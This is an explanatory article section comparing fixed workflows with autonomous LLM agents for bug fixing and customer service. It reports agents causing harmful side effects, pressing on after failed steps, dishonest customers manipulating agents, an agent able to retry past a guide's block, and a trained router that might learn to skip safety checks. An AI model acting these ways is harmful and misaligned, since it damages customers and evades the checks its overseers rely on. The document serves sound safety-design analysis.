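Agentless fixes bugs without letting the model decide what to do next. It solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports, at a cost of $0.70 each. This was the best result of any open-source system at the time, and OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

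Xia and colleagues argued that agents of the time used tools badly, explored without enough control, and couldn't filter out misleading information. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, which made it hard to find the turn where it went wrong. Most of these objections are about weaknesses in the models, which have improved a lot since. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking listed Claude Opus 5 first, with a score of 97.0% at $1.29 per problem. It ran in Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple agent loop.

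The rise from 32% to 97% exaggerates the progress somewhat. SWE-bench Verified uses a different selection of problems, drawn from the same source, and many of its tests are faulty. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. A model that scores 97% must have passed many of these tests, perhaps because its training data included the original fixes.

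The scores also come from different models, so we can't tell from them how a fixed pipeline with Claude Opus 5 would do. They do show that a strong model no longer needs a fixed path to repair most of these bugs. Fixed pipelines remained useful for other purposes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained and tested models with a simplified version of Agentless, partly because it let the training focus on the repair itself.

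### How often free-running agents do harm

An agent can finish its task and still be unsafe, or fail without doing any damage. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) counted harmful side effects, such as an e-mail sent to the wrong person, in 690 simulated office tasks. The agents had 26 tools and could take up to 20 steps.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with harmful side effects |
|---|---|---|
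| GPT-4, original 2024 test | 43% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 38.3% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% |

Better models did far less damage. Some of the change since 2024 comes from corrections to the benchmark. When Styles and Miller ran GPT-4 on both versions, its completion rate was 49% on the original and 57% on the corrected one. The tasks have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

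In Styles and Miller's table, Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3% of the tasks and caused harm in 1.9%, so about four in five of its failures were harmful. For GPT-4 in 2024, the share was less than half. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. In one of the 2026 failures, a user asked for a meeting with a colleague only if the colleague had overdue tasks. The agent booked the meeting even though the tasks were due that day and so weren't overdue.

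If the 1.9% rate applied to a retailer with 1,000 requests a day, an agent would do something harmful about 19 times a day. A fixed workflow would make mistakes too, though WorkBench does not include one for comparison. But the workflow's refund code would limit each mistaken payment to 100 euros, while an agent could do any damage its tools allow.

### Following a procedure under pressure

Two studies of customer service come closer to comparing the safety of the two designs. One design in *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a company's whole procedure and all its tools in a single prompt. In the other, code moved through the procedure one task at a time and gave the model only the instructions and tools for the current task. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, unnecessary or out of order.

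With GPT-4o, the single prompt scored 0.564 on average and the controlled design scored 0.717. Both scored about 0.87 when everything went normally. When a tool failed, the single prompt scored 0.511 and the controlled design scored 0.857. When the customer left out necessary information, the scores were 0.309 and 0.530, respectively. The single-prompt agent often carried on despite these problems, much as a refund agent might pay after failing to find out who owns an order.

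The designers had foreseen these problems, and the right response was to skip the steps that could no longer run. The test therefore doesn't show how well a fixed procedure works when unforeseen problems arise. The models are also old, and the researchers work for Observe.AI, which uses the controlled design for customers' calls.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, in simulated customer service. The agent was free to choose its actions, but it had a guide, a second model that followed a chart of the company's policy. Code recorded how far each request had progressed, and before the agent replied to the customer, the guide gave it the next required step. For comparison, the paper tested an agent on its own and an agent with a check before every change to a customer's account.

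| Measure | Agent alone | Check before changes | Workflow guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks solved in all four attempts | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Telecom tasks solved in all four attempts | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |
| Telecom runs with the right result and procedure | 17.5% | 13.1% | 56.2% |
| Successful attacks by dishonest airline customers | 20.0% | 12.5% | 8.7% |

The guide helped most with telecom support, where the agent must diagnose a fault, give instructions and verify the result in the right order. A check on account changes comes too late to catch errors in that order, because many of the earlier steps don't change the account. In the attacks, customers made false claims about what they were entitled to. With the guide, such a claim counts only if a tool result confirms it.

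The attack rates come from 20 tasks with four attempts each. Of those 80 attacks, about 16 succeeded against the agent alone, 10 against the agent with the simpler check, and 7 against the agent with the guide. The guide clearly improved on the agent alone, but it stopped only about three more attacks than the simpler check. With ordinary customers, the simpler check was slightly better than the guide at preventing forbidden changes to airline bookings.

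The agent did not get better at completing permitted changes in any of the three areas when it had the chart in its prompt but not the separate guide. In retail, the share of tasks it solved every time fell from 57.5% to 35.0%. A procedure in a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for code that tracks the steps.

Even the guide doesn't enforce a fixed path, because it blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. An agent that ignores the warning and immediately tries again can make the change. Kang and colleagues say the guide shouldn't be the only safeguard for high-stakes actions.

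### When the pipeline breaks the rules

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, found that a fixed workflow can also create risk by losing information between stages. In simulated identity checks at a bank, they compared one agent with a fixed pipeline in which separate stages interviewed the customer, did research and made the decision. Each stage passed only a summary to the next. When a fact relevant to the bank's rules had to pass through two handoffs, the pipeline lost it in 9 of 16 cases with Qwen2.5-32B, and in 1 of 30 with the stronger gpt-4.1-mini.

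The single agent lost none by definition, because it had no handoffs. All the designs did badly, with only 8 of 596 runs completing the task within the rules. The study is therefore better evidence of how a pipeline can break a rule than of which design is safer. With an orchestrator, losing a warning sign let a hidden owner escape screening, and losing evidence that cleared a customer led to a needless escalation.

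The smaller loss with the stronger model is consistent with the diminishing returns from coordination seen in teams of agents. A developer who split a task to help a weak model may find that a better model works more safely with the whole case in one context. The reason for keeping payments behind fixed code doesn't weaken in the same way, because a spending limit works regardless of the model's ability.

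### When a model writes the path

*Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write workflows for Dify from plain descriptions. Some workflows passed the checks on format and logic but still failed when they ran. Workflows by the best of the 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed the checks 80.2% of the time but solved only 60.2% of the test cases. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 62.5% and 35.0%.

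Most models did worse when the user asked for changes in later rounds. Common mistakes included connecting incompatible steps and leaving some steps unconnected. Automatic repairs and up to five attempts raised GPT-5.2's success rate by six percentage points. These models are about a year old, so current ones probably write better workflows.

Some systems write a new workflow for every request. *OOPMAS* (2026) reports that this approach solved 92.4% of a mixed set of problems with GPT-5.2, about 27 points more than a fixed workflow found by automatic search. With the much weaker GPT-5-nano, it solved fewer problems than the fixed workflow (51.0% versus 65.4%) because the small model wrote unreliable code.

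The network that Taparia and colleagues trained chooses from 41,904 valid combinations of workflow, tools and budgets, and also assembles the prompts. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it doubled the success rate on airline customer service, but only from 9% to 18%. Its training rewards correct answers and appropriate tool use, and penalizes extra model calls. The network could therefore learn to skip a safety check that requires an extra call and rarely changes the answer, unless a developer makes that check compulsory.

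Kumar and colleagues also had models write workflows. On eight tasks, their hand-made workflows scored 0.55 on average, while the best model-written ones, which used model-written tools, scored 0.76. On three tasks, however, the models wrote programs that ignored the tools the designers had provided and never called a language model, and some of these programs had hundreds of steps. Most worked well on new examples, and ordinary code is at least repeatable, but they were not the system the designers thought they had specified. Kumar and colleagues leave auditing such workflows to future research.

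### What people can still review

A model-written workflow can be as easy to review as a human-written one if it stays fixed. GPT-5.4 wrote a policy chart for each area of customer service for Kang and colleagues, who compared each chart with the original policy and froze it before the tests. The retailer could do the same with a refund workflow, and would need a new review only when the workflow changed.

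Having people review a new workflow for every e-mail is impractical. At two minutes each, reviewing 1,000 workflows a day would take 33 hours. Software can check each workflow for wrongly connected steps before it runs, but people have to concentrate on the limits that apply to all of them, such as which tools a workflow may use, how much it may spend and which steps it must include. As with CaMeL, they also need to make sure the planning model never reads the customer's e-mail.

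The retailer can also combine the two designs by letting an agent handle the conversation and call the fixed refund workflow as a tool:

```
agent_tools = [search_own_orders, look_up_policy, request_refund]

request_refund(order_number, reason):
    run the fixed refund workflow for the logged-in customer
    return "paid" or "sent to a person"
```

The agent can now connect a corrected order number with an earlier e-mail, ask a question or explain a delay. It can still request a refund at the wrong time or request several, but it can't skip the ownership check, set the amount or exceed the annual limit. Code supplies the customer's identity from the login, so a persuasive e-mail can't make the agent claim a refund for somebody else's order. A reviewer can approve the refund workflow without predicting how each conversation will go. These limits hold only if the agent has no other way to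 pay, because with the payment credential it could bypass the workflow.
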